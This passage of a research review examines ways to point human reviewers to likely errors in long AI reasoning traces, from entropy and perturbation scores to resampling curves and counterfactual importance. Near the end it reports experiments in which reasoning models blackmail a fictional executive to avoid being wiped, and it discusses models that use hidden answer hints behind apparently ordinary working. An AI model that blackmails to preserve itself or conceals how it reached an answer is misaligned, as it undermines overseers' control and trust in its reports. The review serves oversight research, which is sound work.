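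Their own method, which gives the last two rows of the table, tests how sensitive the model's token probabilities are to small disturbances. Before a model processes text, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a tiny amount of random noise to the embeddings of everything before a written token and measure how much that token's probability changes. In one run, the probability of "At" fell only from 25.2% to 24.8%, while that of "left" fell from 77.3% to 69.6%. The adversarial version replaces the random noise with a small change in the direction that makes the whole answer less likely. It needs only one extra forward pass and one backward pass through the network, which took 0.28 seconds for an answer that had taken almost 13 seconds to write.

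This improvement suggests that part of the problem is how people measure uncertainty. But the method requires the model's weights, so outside reviewers of closed models cannot use it. Even the best result at 10% leaves out the first error in more than half of the answers.

Some correct steps that these rules flag are still worth showing. Wen and colleagues took answers with no wrong steps and had the model rewrite each flagged sentence ten times. On maths problems, for Llama, one of the older models, the riskiest sentence in the top 10% came out wrong in 23% of rewrites when they ranked by highest entropy and in 31% when they ranked by adversarial perturbation. An auditor assessing a model's reliability would want to see those steps, but the pharmacist would not, because she has only this one order to check.

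### Asking the model how confident it is

Stated confidence does worst of all, at least in models without special training in long reasoning. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four such models solve mathematics problems and state, after each step, how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. He kept only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which left 3,873 solutions, 2,017 of them with an error. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step. On a separate test with known errors, it had found the exact step in 85 out of 100 cases.

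The models stated high confidence even in the step where their reasoning first went wrong, with averages between 95.3% and 99.9%. Their confidence in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors in Llama, and at 1.6% or fewer in the other three models. Even in Llama, such a drop is only weak evidence of an error, because it also occurred at 4.1% of comparable steps in correct solutions.

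Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, while a rule that ignored content and treated later steps as more suspect scored 0.69 to 0.74. This gap is not a good reason to send reviewers to the end of the trace, because Theron counted every step from the first error onward as wrong, which concentrates the wrong steps there. In the vial trace, this labelling makes steps 2 to 7 wrong and gives the position rule a perfect AUROC of 1. If only step 2 counts as wrong, the same rule scores 0.17, because step 2 comes later than only one of the six correct steps. Zhu and colleagues marked where errors began and found that most began early.

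Theron also compared steps only with others of the same number, which removes the effect of position. Stated confidence then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the labelling quirk.

Models do respond to doubt when someone else supplies it. Theron cut the solutions right after the wrong step and inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95%. With the low figure, the models reached the right answer more often, by 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. But the same low figure after a *correct* step made models abandon sound reasoning. Llama gained 10.2 points after wrong steps and lost 13.0 points after correct ones. If a developer sent flagged steps back to Llama instead of to a person, the flags would have to be right at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. None of the entropy rules above comes near that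 in a long trace with a single error. A false flag sent to a human reviewer wastes some of their time, which is usually better than losing a correct answer.

### Calibration deeper in the trace

Confidence has to be well calibrated if it is used as the probability of being correct, rather than only to rank steps. It is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that about 80% of answers with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers group predictions into bands by confidence and calculate the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band, is the expected calibration error, which is zero for perfect calibration.

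Good calibration doesn't imply a good ranking. A model that gets 63% of its answers right and reports 63% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which steps to read first.

Zhao measured calibration at each step on 300 school arithmetic problems. He derived a confidence from each step's average token probability and compared it with whether the final answer was right. The calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, so a model's probabilities seem to be less reliable later in a trace.

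A nearly constant confidence score could explain the reported errors more simply. At the first step, Zhao's formula gave all 300 problems a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, and he notes that average confidence hardly changed at later steps. The model got 63% of the answers right, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.63 accounts for nearly all of the initial error. Few solutions have an eighth step (42 in one of Zhao's tables and 25 in another), and problems that need eight steps are probably harder. If the model got half of those right, a constant confidence of 0.81 would by itself produce the reported error of 0.31.

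Zhao acknowledges that he had no labels for individual steps and that his test for a trend was not significant (p = 0.45). His figures are a good reason not to treat token probabilities as the chances of being right, but they do not establish that a model gets worse at judging its own steps as its reasoning goes on.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Zhu and colleagues compared the *level* of entropy at the start of an error with the level around it, averaged over many traces. Wei and colleagues used the *change* in entropy to classify single steps. Both results can be true, as the made-up threshold example suggests.

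The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B appears in both studies. It wrote the traces for Zhu and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues used it to score existing solutions, so its entropy measured how well it could predict another writer's text. The original writer may have been uncertain at a step that a second model predicts easily. A review tool should therefore log probabilities when the model writes the trace, rather than reconstruct them later with a different model.

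The data differ too. Solutions in the ProcessBench sample average four to six steps, which leaves little low-uncertainty text to compare a spike with. Competition traces from a reasoning model are much longer. Zhu and colleagues also counted only errors that stopped the model from reaching the right answer, while ProcessBench's annotators marked the first wrong step.

The kind of error probably matters most. Entropy may reveal an error when the model gave similar probabilities to a right and a wrong continuation, as with "left" and "right", but is very unlikely to when the model gave a wrong method high probability, as in the invented step 2. The best detection method also seems to differ for factual errors. When Wen and colleagues had models write biographies of celebrities, perturbation was no longer the best way to find false claims. Generating several versions and checking which claims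 recur worked best, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.89. That method had been among the weaker ones on reasoning problems because it also flags the sentences that follow from an error.

Uncertainty works better for choosing which *traces* to read. In Wei and colleagues' data, entropy fell further during correct solutions than incorrect ones in all five models, though the pattern was weaker for two of them on some problems. Zhao found that when answer entropy never rose from one step to the next, the model was right 68.8% of the time, against 46.8% when it rose at least once. On a harder set of 500 problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. The total drop in entropy did not predict whether the model was right.

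Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, saw much the same thing in reasoning models. Entropy settled towards zero in correct traces but stayed noisy in incorrect ones, with occasional spikes. They read the text around individual spikes and found no consistent pattern. They also sampled five traces per problem and compared rules for choosing one. On a 2025 competition, choosing the trace with the lowest entropy raised one model's accuracy from 40% to 48% but lowered another's from 67% to 60%. Choosing the trace with the fewest sudden jumps raised the two models' accuracy to 53% and 69%.

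A team with 40 traces and time to review ten could reasonably use entropy to choose them. It would still miss many errors, since almost a third of the steady solutions in Zhao's smaller test were wrong. Within a chosen trace, the case for ranking steps by average entropy is weak. Ranking them by highest entropy or by perturbation would be better for anyone who has the necessary access.

### Two earlier ways of directing people's attention

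The idea of pointing people to uncertain text predates reasoning models. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 30 programmers working with AI-suggested code. Each suggestion had either no highlighting, highlights on the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, or highlights on the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than highlighting nothing, but highlighting likely edits helped the programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they preferred it.

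Wen and colleagues' puzzle may explain this, because code is full of choices like the one between "At" and "After". When a variable has many good names, each one gets a low probability. Wen and colleagues also looked for a better signal, using an experiment that imitated a person inspecting the flagged steps. GPT-5.6 checked the top 10% of steps in doubtful answers and told the original model about any mistakes. On 100 precalculus problems, Llama got 33% right in one attempt and 43% by majority vote over several attempts. It got 44% right when GPT-5.6 inspected the highest-entropy steps, and 51% when adversarial perturbation guided the inspection. These gaps are uncertain with only 100 problems, and the inspector was a strong AI model, so the experiment cannot show whether tired humans would benefit as much. The programmer study's negative result still matters because that study tested its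 highlights on people.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). To train a model that checks reasoning, they built PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of mathematics solutions. Human labelling is expensive, and a checker learns little from obviously bad solutions. So they mainly gave labellers convincing solutions that reached a wrong answer, where "convincing" meant that their best checker so far rated them highly. They retrained the checker as labels came in and used the new version to choose the next batch. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

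This strategy is designed to find confident errors. It would pick a solution like the one for the vials, but only if someone already knew that the answer was 253. That requirement is an obstacle for live review, where the pharmacist reads the trace because she does not know the answer. The strategy also selected whole solutions, so the labellers still had to read each one up to its first mistake.

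Later researchers have tried to use fewer human labels. Wang and colleagues still start from answers they know to be wrong, but have an AI auditor do the reading. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) studies how to choose which training questions people should label when none have known answers. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was not a dependable guide. When the researchers sorted questions into fifths by entropy, the model did better on the most uncertain fifth than on the next one. The same happened with self-certainty, another measure based on probabilities. The researchers then switched to counting the points where a model takes back an earlier claim and starts on another path. They detect these points from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When people labelled only the 29.3% of questions that this method selected, the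 trained model outperformed one trained on a fully labelled set.

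## Choosing the steps where the answer could change

A model can be uncertain about wording that doesn't affect its answer, such as whether to write "At" or "After" in the logic puzzle. A reviewer might therefore prefer to read the steps where the answer could still have changed. Researchers who study game-playing and driving programs worked on this idea years before reasoning models existed, and they tested it on people.

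### Important moments in games and driving

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each moment the agent is in some state, such as a position in a game, and picks an action. Many agents learn Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s. A single game can contain thousands of states, so a person judging the agent, like a reviewer with a long trace, may have too much to check in full.

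Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, rank states by the gap between the best and the worst available action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The gap is large when a wrong move would lead to a much worse result, for example when a ghost is right behind Pac-Man, and small when every move leads to about the same result. Their program keeps the five highest-ranked moments and shows each as a clip of 40 states to give viewers some context.

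Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Pac-Man agents trained for different lengths of time. Participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first study, with 40 people, the odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with the program's clips as with random ones, which would raise a 60% success rate to 78%. The odds were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. A second version of the program avoids showing similar moments twice. In a study with 48 people, the odds on the hardest comparison were 4.2 times as high with this version as with the first. More confident participants were not reliably more accurate, and Amir and Amir suspect that people did not realise what the clips left out.

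Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from the agent's policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. They call a state critical if the entropy of those probabilities falls below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

Critical states are those where the agent is surest, the opposite of what the uncertainty rules select. This makes sense because of how these agents learn. Their training rewards them for succeeding and also for acting as randomly as possible, so they act at random when the choice makes little difference. If such an agent strongly prefers one action, it has learned that the action matters. (Huang and colleagues also define a version based on Q-values, which requires the best action to beat the average action by more than t. They found it more reliable in practice.)

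Low entropy in a language model doesn't have that meaning, because most of it comes from predictable wording. In the vial trace, step 7 has the lowest average entropy, followed by steps 1, 3 and 6, which tie, so reversing the entropy rule would also miss step 2.

In a first study of critical states, 72 people judged agents that play Pong, a simple table-tennis video game. Huang and colleagues built the sets of critical states by hand and put a defect in some of them. Trust dropped sharply when a set showed the agent confidently making a wrong move at a critical moment, but not when a set lacked a moment that people would consider critical.

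The second study used two driving agents that crashed about equally often, although the weaker one failed in some simple traffic situations. Each of sixty people saw either ten critical states from each agent, ten random states, or a minute of ordinary driving. Only those who had seen critical states took control from the weaker agent significantly more often than from the stronger one.

Both methods depend on what the agent has learned to treat as important. If a self-driving car doesn't treat red lights as critical, its selection will not include any. Amir and Amir raise the same concern about weak agents, whose Q-values may be too inaccurate to identify the states people care about.

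One way to reduce this dependence is to compare two agents. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, present an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which looks for states where two policies choose different actions:

π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

The program follows one agent through the game. Whenever the other would have acted differently, the program lets it go its own way for a fixed number of moves and then compares the states the two have reached:

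Im = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

V is the sum of both agents' ratings of a state, after rescaling. If the agents overtake a car on different sides and end up in equally good positions, the disagreement scores close to zero.

Amitai and Amir showed 74 people clips of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. In all three pairings of agents, people who saw disagreements identified the better agent more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, perhaps because one clip showed its frog leaping between logs. In a second study, 45 people compared driving styles, and disagreements were clearly better in only one comparison.

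Later results are less favourable to clips of important moments. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that HIGHLIGHTS helped people work out a Pac-Man agent's priorities, but splitting the agent's expected reward into its sources helped more. In *SySLLM* (2025), Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir had a language model describe agents in writing. Participants preferred the descriptions to clips and identified agents at least as well with them. All of these studies asked people to judge an agent's general behaviour, which a good description can convey. Finding the one wrong move in a particular game would be closer to the pharmacist's task, but none of the studies tested that.

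### Following the answer through a trace

Language models do not usually come with Q-values for their reasoning steps, but resampling can show how much the outcome depends on each step. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) look for forking tokens, where choosing a different but plausible token leads to a very different outcome. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state might write "The current year is". If it continues with 2021, it will probably answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it continues with 2024, King Charles.

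Their method starts with one complete response. At each token t, they take every alternative token w that had enough probability, restart the model from each one several times, and record the final answers. They then combine the answers into an outcome distribution:

o(t) = Σ p(w) · o(t, w)

Here p(w) is the probability of token w, and o(t, w) is the distribution of answers that follow it. A statistical test then checks whether the distribution changes abruptly anywhere in the response.

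Bigelow and colleagues found forking tokens in many responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, across seven tasks. Some of these tokens were punctuation marks, which a reviewer can't judge on their own, so a review tool would have to show the whole sentence and enough of the preceding text to understand it.

It is cheaper to resample once per step. Let s(k) be the share of runs, restarted after step k, that end in the same answer as the original trace, and let s(0) be the share when the model starts from the question alone. Plotting these values gives an answer-share curve. The size of the change at step k is

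d(k) = |s(k) − s(k−1)|

A decision point is a step where the share changes sharply, and a decision-boundary rule shows the reviewer the steps with the largest changes.

One can also stop the model partway and make it answer immediately. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) does this every 30 tokens, sampling five short completions each time and counting how many match the final answer. This takes much less compute than letting each run finish, but it measures what the model would answer at that point, which may differ from what it would answer after further reasoning.

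*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the "verdict", the probability that the final answer will be correct given the text so far, from the "commitment", the probability that the model would be correct if it had to answer now. The verdict has no predictable trend, because it already includes any improvement one could expect from further reasoning. The commitment can rise predictably, for example when a model can only guess before it does a long calculation and its immediate answers improve as it writes the calculation out. Resampled curves behave like the verdict, and forced-answer curves like the commitment.

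### The curve for the vial trace

Suppose someone restarts the model many times at each point in the vial trace and counts the runs that end at 252. As before, the figures are invented.

| Step | Text | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two doses for each of 1,200 patients makes 2,400 doses. | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | Add 5% for waste: 2,520 doses. | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
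| 3 | At 10 doses a vial, that is 252 vials. | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| 4 | Is there stock already? Assume none. | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| 5 | Round up? No need. | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.16 |
| 6 | Check: 252 × 10 = 2,520. | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.03 |
| 7 | Answer: 252 vials. | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.01 |

The two largest changes are at steps 4 and 5. After the model raises a practical question, it sometimes adds a few spare vials, until step 5 rules that out. With a budget of two steps, the pharmacist sees the same harmless pair that the entropy rule selected.

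Step 2 ranks third. It determines the number, but it hardly changes the curve because the model nearly always adds 5% for this question. Starting from the question alone, nine in ten runs end at 252.

Suppose the share had been 0.50 before both step 1 and step 2 because the model divided by 0.95 in about half its runs. Step 2 would then raise the share by 0.47, easily the largest change, so the rule would show step 2 to the pharmacist, as the entropy rule did when the model was uncertain throughout that step.

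Small changes are also hard to measure. With 20 runs at each point, a share of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the change at step 2. Even this rough estimate would take about 10,000 runs for a 500-step trace.

### After the answer is settled

Researchers also use "commitment" more loosely, to mean the point at which a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measures a model's confidence in its final answer after each sentence. Across 3,119 traces, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sentence that produced the largest rise came after only 13 to 23% of the tokens in traces from a Gemma 4 model, and after 43 to 68% in traces from gpt-oss-20b.

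Showing only the steps before the model settles on its answer could save a reviewer a lot of reading. Any flawed step that changed the answer must be among them. If a model settles after 20% of a 20,000-word trace, only the first 4,000 words can contain such a step. A reviewer who reads 1,200 words then covers 30% of the relevant text, instead of 6% of the whole trace.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activations to detect when they had committed to an answer. They tested nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each step they used the logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to activations from earlier layers to see which token is most likely at that point. They counted a model as committed when the token for the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether that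 answer had already appeared in the text.

The two signals matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The rate was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic benchmark, but only 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0% of mismatches, they say the internal signal had already stabilised while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

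They used two interventions to test whether the model needed this text. Replacing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. They also cut traces short, and accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut at one of these steps than at a random step in the same trace. So much of this text, though it looked thoughtful, was probably unnecessary for the answer.

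The study is less informative about wrong answers, because its signal is the probability of the *correct* answer. In the vial trace, it would track the probability of 253 and might never show that the model had settled on 252. The most common type of mismatch also seems to require only that the signal hardly moves, so it could include steps where the correct answer was already in the text but the model had not settled on it.

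Other evidence on timing is mixed. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model usually comes to prefer its eventual answer before that answer can be read from the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a model as committed only once its immediate answer is correct and stays correct at every later checkpoint. By that test, models mostly commit near the end of the trace. An early preference can still change, so a reviewer who plans to skip the rest of a trace should use the stricter test.

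Skipping the other steps is also riskier when she is looking for misconduct. In the altered vial trace, the remark about the order form comes in step 6, when the answer is almost settled and the curve barely moves.

### Why an error the model always makes stays hidden

The vial example is an instance of a general argument against decision-boundary rules:

1. The rule scores a step by the difference between the answer shares before and after it, and both shares come from the same model.
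2. Suppose that the model, restarted just before a flawed step, makes the same error in a proportion p of runs.
3. Then only the remaining 1 − p of runs avoid the error, so the share can change by at most 1 − p at that step.
4. A long trace usually contains harmless steps where the share changes by more than that.
5. So when p is close to 1, a rule with a small budget shows the harmless steps and leaves out the error.

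The third point follows from how the shares add up. Let A be the share of runs that reach the original answer after making the error, and B the share that reach it after avoiding the error. The share before the step is pA + (1 − p)B, and afterwards it is A, assuming that different wordings of the error have the same effect. The change is therefore

A − [pA + (1 − p)B] = (1 − p)(A − B)

A − B is at most 1, so the change is at most 1 − p. In the vial trace, A is 0.97. If runs that divide by 0.95 never end at 252, B is 0, and the model must make the error in 0.90 / 0.97 = 93% of runs. Only the other 7% of runs avoid the error, so the curve rises by only 0.07.

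The fourth point is the weakest, because it depends on the trace. If steps 4 and 5 had not moved the curve, step 2 would have ranked first with a change of 0.07. A budget of three steps would also have been enough to include it. But a 20,000-word trace has many more harmless steps that could outrank the error.

The limit of 1 − p does not apply to forced answers. After step 1, a model that has to answer immediately might guess, whereas after step 2 it only has to divide by 10. The share of forced answers at 252 could therefore jump at step 2 even if the model adds 5% every time. The rule would then show the pharmacist the flawed step. However, correctly dividing by 0.95 at step 2 would produce the same kind of jump towards 253. The jump only shows where the model did the important calculation, so she would have to notice the error herself.

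A given model seems to fail some problems almost every time. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a method for turning failed solutions into correct ones. DART shows the model one of its own steps and asks for a fundamentally different approach, using the correct answer as guidance. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved some problems that the same model had failed in all 1,024 independent attempts. A model with even a 0.3% chance of success would fail that many times in a row only about 5% of the time. Resampling such a problem from the start may not produce a single correct run to compare with, in which case the curve could still move, but only between wrong answers.

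The first premise does not hold for DART, which changes the prompt so that the new runs no longer come from the model's usual distribution. On competition mathematics, even a version of DART without the correct answer recovered 158 failed problems, slightly more than the 148 recovered by resampling individual steps.

### Errors that decision points do expose

The argument doesn't apply to the many errors that a model makes only some of the time. Bigelow and colleagues give a clear example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. For most of the first 34 tokens of a GPT-3.5 response, the leading answer among the resampled runs was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the distribution collapsed to Mia Sara, a made-up wrong answer. A reviewer who read the sentence containing that token would be looking at the place where the response went wrong.

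However, a few fresh runs from the question would have used less compute and probably given a warning by disagreeing with the response, since Robin Tunney was the leading answer before the collapse. Fresh runs would also give a warning for the vials when the share starts at 0.50, because they would split about evenly between 252 and 253. Decision points are most useful for errors that rerunning the question would also reveal. The curve also shows where the disagreement occurs, which can save a reviewer a lot of time in a long trace.

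*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives some idea of how often a model's preferred answer changes late in its reasoning. It covers multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered incorrectly. The model scored every option after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its reasoning. On average, in 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead at the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the rest, it took its final lead after the midpoint. Five checkpoints can locate that change only to within a quarter of the trace, and the step that caused the change may not be the flawed one. The model could have misread the image early and then reasoned correctly from the misreading.

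DART has the same ambiguity. It ranks steps by their uncertainty, with extra weight on early ones, and tries to redirect the solution at the top-ranked steps. On 125 problems where redirection sometimes worked, the first success came at an average rank just under 4, compared with nearly 7 when steps were tried in random order. But a model can also fix a failed solution by replacing a sound early step with a different approach, so the step where redirection works may not contain the error.

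The warning sign for some kinds of misconduct is a curve that stays flat. *Self-Commitment Latency* looks for models that use a hint containing the answer while writing out what looks like ordinary working. If the answers a model is forced to give partway through match its final answer almost from the start, it may have had the answer all along. A rule that selects steps with large changes would select none here, and the curve can flag only the trace as a whole. Early agreement is also weak evidence on easy questions, which a model can answer immediately without a hint.

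Comparing a model with a second one seems more promising for errors that the first makes nearly every time. A version of DISAGREEMENTS for reasoning traces could ask another model to continue from each step and flag the steps where the two models' continuations lead to different answers. If the second model divided by 0.95, the continuations would differ at step 2, and the first model would get 252 and the second 253, however sure the first model was. Amitai and Amir tested DISAGREEMENTS only on games and simulated driving. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so a second model might well add 5% too.

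## Measuring how much each step influences the answer

An answer-share curve compares runs restarted after a step with runs restarted before it. In many of the runs restarted before it, the model writes nearly the same step again, which makes the step look less influential than it is. A fairer test would compare the runs that keep the original step only with runs in which the model wrote something different. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure, counterfactual importance, on this idea.

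### Counterfactual importance

One method scores a sentence by restarting the model 100 times from just before it and recording the final answers. It then restarts the model another 100 times from just after the sentence, so that these runs keep it. It discards runs from the first set whose replacement sentence means much the same as the original. The score is the distance between the remaining answers in the first set and the answers in the second.

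Software compares the meaning of each replacement sentence with that of the original. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists is close to 1 when the sentences are about the same thing. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median in the study's data.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

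D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

P(a) is the share of replacement runs that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share of runs keeping the sentence that do. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same for every answer, and it grows when replacement runs often produce answers that are rare in the runs that keep the sentence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Unlike the answer-share curve, which tracks only the original answer, the divergence also reflects shifts between alternative answers.

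The method needs a lot of computing. The traces in the study averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 runs per sentence, one trace takes about 14,400 runs. Each run generates, on average, about half of a 4,200-token trace, which brings the total to some 30 million tokens.

### Which sentences score highest

Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, on ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. A language model labelled every sentence by its function. Planning sentences ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula") scored high, as did expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier"). Calculations and recalled facts scored lower. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern.

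Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence gave a different ranking, with calculations first. A calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but an earlier plan may already have made the calculation almost inevitable, and counterfactual importance attributes more of the effect to the plan.

Someone looking for mistakes may want to see the less influential steps. Calculations and recalled facts made up 53% of the sentences and tend to rank low in influence, but a wrong figure or a misremembered formula would usually be in one of them. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because resampling requires answers that vary. This excludes problems the model nearly always gets wrong, where confident errors are most likely.

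### How one sentence rescued an answer

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero does not count.

The model wrote the wrong answer, 20, in sentence 8 and repeated it in sentence 11. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where it suggested converting the number to decimal first. The conversion gave 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 binary digits. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because it proposed a plan and did not yet contain a result.

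Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that began by writing the first digit as 0110. The other two led to the right answer. One of these, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", nearly paraphrases the original, which is why the filter for meaning is necessary.

A reviewer who could see only the top-ranked sentence would read a sound suggestion that saved the answer. The mistake was five sentences earlier.

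### Scores for the vial trace

The invented vial trace can be scored from its answer shares if the share before each step stands in for the replacement share. Before step 2, 90% of runs end at 252 vials, and afterwards 97% do. Grouping all other answers together gives

0.90 ln(0.90 / 0.97) + 0.10 ln(0.10 / 0.03) ≈ 0.05 nats

Step 4, the assumption about stock, scores about 0.15, and step 5, the remark about rounding, scores about 0.18. Step 6 scores 0.03, and steps 1 and 3 score almost 0. Step 7 would score infinity, because every run that keeps it ends at 252 and the formula then divides by zero. The study avoids this by ignoring sentences that come after the point where more than 98% of runs give the same answer.

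With a budget of two, the pharmacist again gets steps 4 and 5. Step 5 now ranks above step 4, even though the share moved slightly more at step 4, because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping the distributions would give step 4 a score of 0.30 and step 5 a score of 0.11.

In the variant where the model divides by 0.95 about half the time, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.97 at step 2. The step then scores about 1.08 nats, far more than any other step, and the pharmacist sees the error.

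These figures leave out the filter for meaning, and a perfect filter would change the result. In the original version, the model adds 5% again in about 93 of 100 runs, which the filter would discard. The other seven runs divide by 0.95 and never end at 252, so step 2 would score about 3.5 nats and easily rank first. Counterfactual importance can therefore reveal an error that doesn't show in the answer-share curve, as long as the model sometimes avoids that error.

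Seven runs are not many, though, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten differing replacements remain. The real filter might also fail here. "Add 5% for waste" and "divide by 0.95 for waste" are about the same subject, so an embedding model could easily rate them as similar. The filter would then discard the runs that avoid the mistake.

### Reading influence from attention

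Two other methods in *Thought Anchors* use the model's attention weights. The 14-billion-parameter model has 1,920 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. Most heads spread attention widely, but some consistently focus on the same few earlier sentences. The researchers call these receiver heads and identify them using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest.

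Planning, backtracking and self-checking sentences got the most attention from receiver heads, and calculations got very little. The heads also seem to matter for reasoning. Accuracy was 64% with the network intact, 28% after the researchers disabled the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, and 37% after they disabled the same number of other heads. (Disabling 256 made much less difference.)

Recording attention takes almost no extra compute, but attention is a poor substitute for resampling. The correlation between the attention a sentence got and its effect on later sentences in resampled runs averaged only 0.22. Attention also depends partly on a sentence's position in the trace.

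The other method, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. In the base-16 trace, it linked sentence 12, where the model raised a doubt about leading zeros, to sentence 43, where it arrived at 19, and to sentence 66, where it explained the discrepancy. A review tool could use such links to decide which earlier lines to display beside a selected step. The links correlate only weakly with resampling results, at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the measured changes may be artefacts.

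### When a deleted idea comes back

Replacing a sentence does not always remove its idea, because the model may restate it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this with a resilience score. They restart the model at the sentence and search the new text for its closest match. If the match is close enough, they restart again from there. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives. They then compute a stricter form of counterfactual importance, using only runs in which the idea never returns.

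The researchers tested four reasoning models in a fictional office. The model reads company emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 restarts per sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every type of sentence. With the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out, such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten exposure.

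Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. They disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other type of sentence, and scored between 0.001 and 0.003 on the stricter measure. Macar and colleagues read this as a sign that such statements justify the blackmail more than they cause it. They do not treat it as proof, since the written text may not match what happens inside the network.

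An influence ranking would place these sentences near the bottom, although a misconduct reviewer would want to see them.

### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Editing the text by hand takes far fewer resources than generating replacements. A researcher can insert "Actually, I'm not sure about this." into the trace and see whether the answer changes. In one example from Macar and colleagues, the model kept discussing the executive's keycard after the inserted sentence.

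Researchers compared handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning with sentences the model produced when restarted at the same point. Both expressed the same kind of doubt or ethical concern. The handwritten sentences changed the blackmail rate very little on average. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. In the text immediately around the insertion, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. A handwritten sentence often doesn't fit what came before, so the model ignores it or quickly returns to its earlier line of thought. The experimenter may then conclude that doubt has no influence, even though the model would have responded to a doubt in its own words.

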